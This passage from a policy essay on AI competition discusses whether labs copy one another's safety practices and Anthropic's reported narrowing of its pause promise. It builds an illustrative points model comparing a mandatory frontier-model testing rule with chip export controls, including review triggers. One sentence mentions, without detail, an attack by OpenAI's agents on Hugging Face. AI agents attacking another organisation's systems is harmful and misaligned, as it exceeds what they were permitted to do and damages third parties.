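It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's response Anthropic caused. OpenAI linked the pilots to its obligations under the White House Accord, and it was under pressure over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Companies also compete for the same employees, which gives them a reason to copy one another that the American and Chinese governments lack. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become more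 interested in the practice.

The second case is Anthropic's policy of February 2026. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to the news site Semafor. The threshold table supports part of this reasoning, since a leader loses less by pausing alone. But the condition removes the promise in a close race, which is when Armstrong and his co-authors expect the fewest precautions. If two evenly matched companies both adopted the policy, neither would have to pause, even if each were willing to pause alongside the other. Adding a promise to pause *whenever the other does* would fix that, provided each could check that the other had paused. A state that made its safety rules depend on its lead would need to add the same promise.

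### A full assessment

Suppose a frontrunner has a six-month lead and is considering two measures for the next two years. One is a safety rule that makes developers test each new frontier model and wait 60 days before using it to build another. The rule covers every company that sells in the country, so developers would gain little by moving abroad. The other is a chip control that restricts the rival's companies from buying or renting chips.

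All the inputs below are illustrative. One point equals the value the government puts on one month of lead. The government has to judge this value openly because nobody can measure it.

| Illustrative input | Points |
|---|---|
| Safety rule: less risk of catastrophe | +1.5 |
| Safety rule: lead lost, after allowing for a rival that speeds up but has less to copy | −1.0 |
| Matching: lead recovered and risk reduced again | +2.5 if it happens |
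| Chip control: lead gained if nobody responds | +2.4 |
| Substitution and circumvention | −1.2 |
| Retaliation | −4.0 if it happens (20 percent chance) |
| Hedging by allies | −0.2 |

The figures for the chip control assume that a tenfold difference in compute is equivalent to twelve months of lead. The control would cut the rival's compute from 10 units to 6.3, but the rival replaces some of the lost compute and ends up with 7.9.

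The government also has to estimate the chance that the rival will match the safety rule under each option. Here the chance is 10 percent with the safety rule alone. Adding the export control reduces it to 4 percent, because the rival trusts the frontrunner less. Offering to drop the control in return for a verified matching rule raises it to 25 percent.

| Option | Calculation | Expected points |
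|---|---|---|
| Safety rule alone | 1.5 − 1.0 + 10% × 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Chip control alone | 2.4 − 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Both, without conditions | 0.5 + 4% × 2.5 + 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Both, with the offer | 0.5 + 25% × 2.5 + 75% × 0.2 | 1.28 |

Without the offer, adding the export control to the safety rule gains only 0.05 points, because the damage to trust cancels most of the control's benefit. If the control removed any chance of the rival matching the rule, the rule would be better alone. With the offer, the control is mainly useful as something to trade. Making the offer is still better than adopting both measures unconditionally, unless the rival would secretly cheat more than about three quarters of the times it accepted.

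The government should decide in advance which results would change its mind. These limits follow from the same illustrative inputs.

| Result at a six-monthly review | Safety rule | Chip control |
|---|---|---|
| The rival adopts a matching rule and inspectors confirm it | Tighten, if the rival does too | Trade away in stages |
| The rule is costing more than 1.5 months of lead | Shorten the wait, or end the rule if that fails | Keep |
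| Tests find more dangerous behaviour than expected | Tighten | Keep |
| The rival's compute passes 8.3 units through rentals or smuggling | Keep | Tighten |
| The rival's compute passes 8.3 units through domestic chips | Keep | Trade away while it still has value, otherwise end |
| The rival retaliates | Keep | End if that has more than a 25 percent chance of stopping the retaliation |

At 8.3 units, the control's lead falls to one month, which is just enough to offset the expected retaliation and the allies' hedging. The 25 percent is the control's benefit at its present level, 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 point after the allies' hedging, divided by the 4 points lost to retaliation.

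Releasing compute in stages would protect the frontrunner if the agreement failed. The export control withholds about 2 units of compute, so the frontrunner could release half a unit after each successful six-monthly inspection. The rival would then need to comply for two years to receive all of it. This follows Osgood's advice to keep each step small.

The law should also specify what happens if a review is late or inconclusive. A safety rule that nobody has matched could expire after two years, since the threat of expiry gives the rival a reason to match it. The chip control should continue until a review finds that it no longer does more good than harm, so that the rival can't end it simply by waiting.
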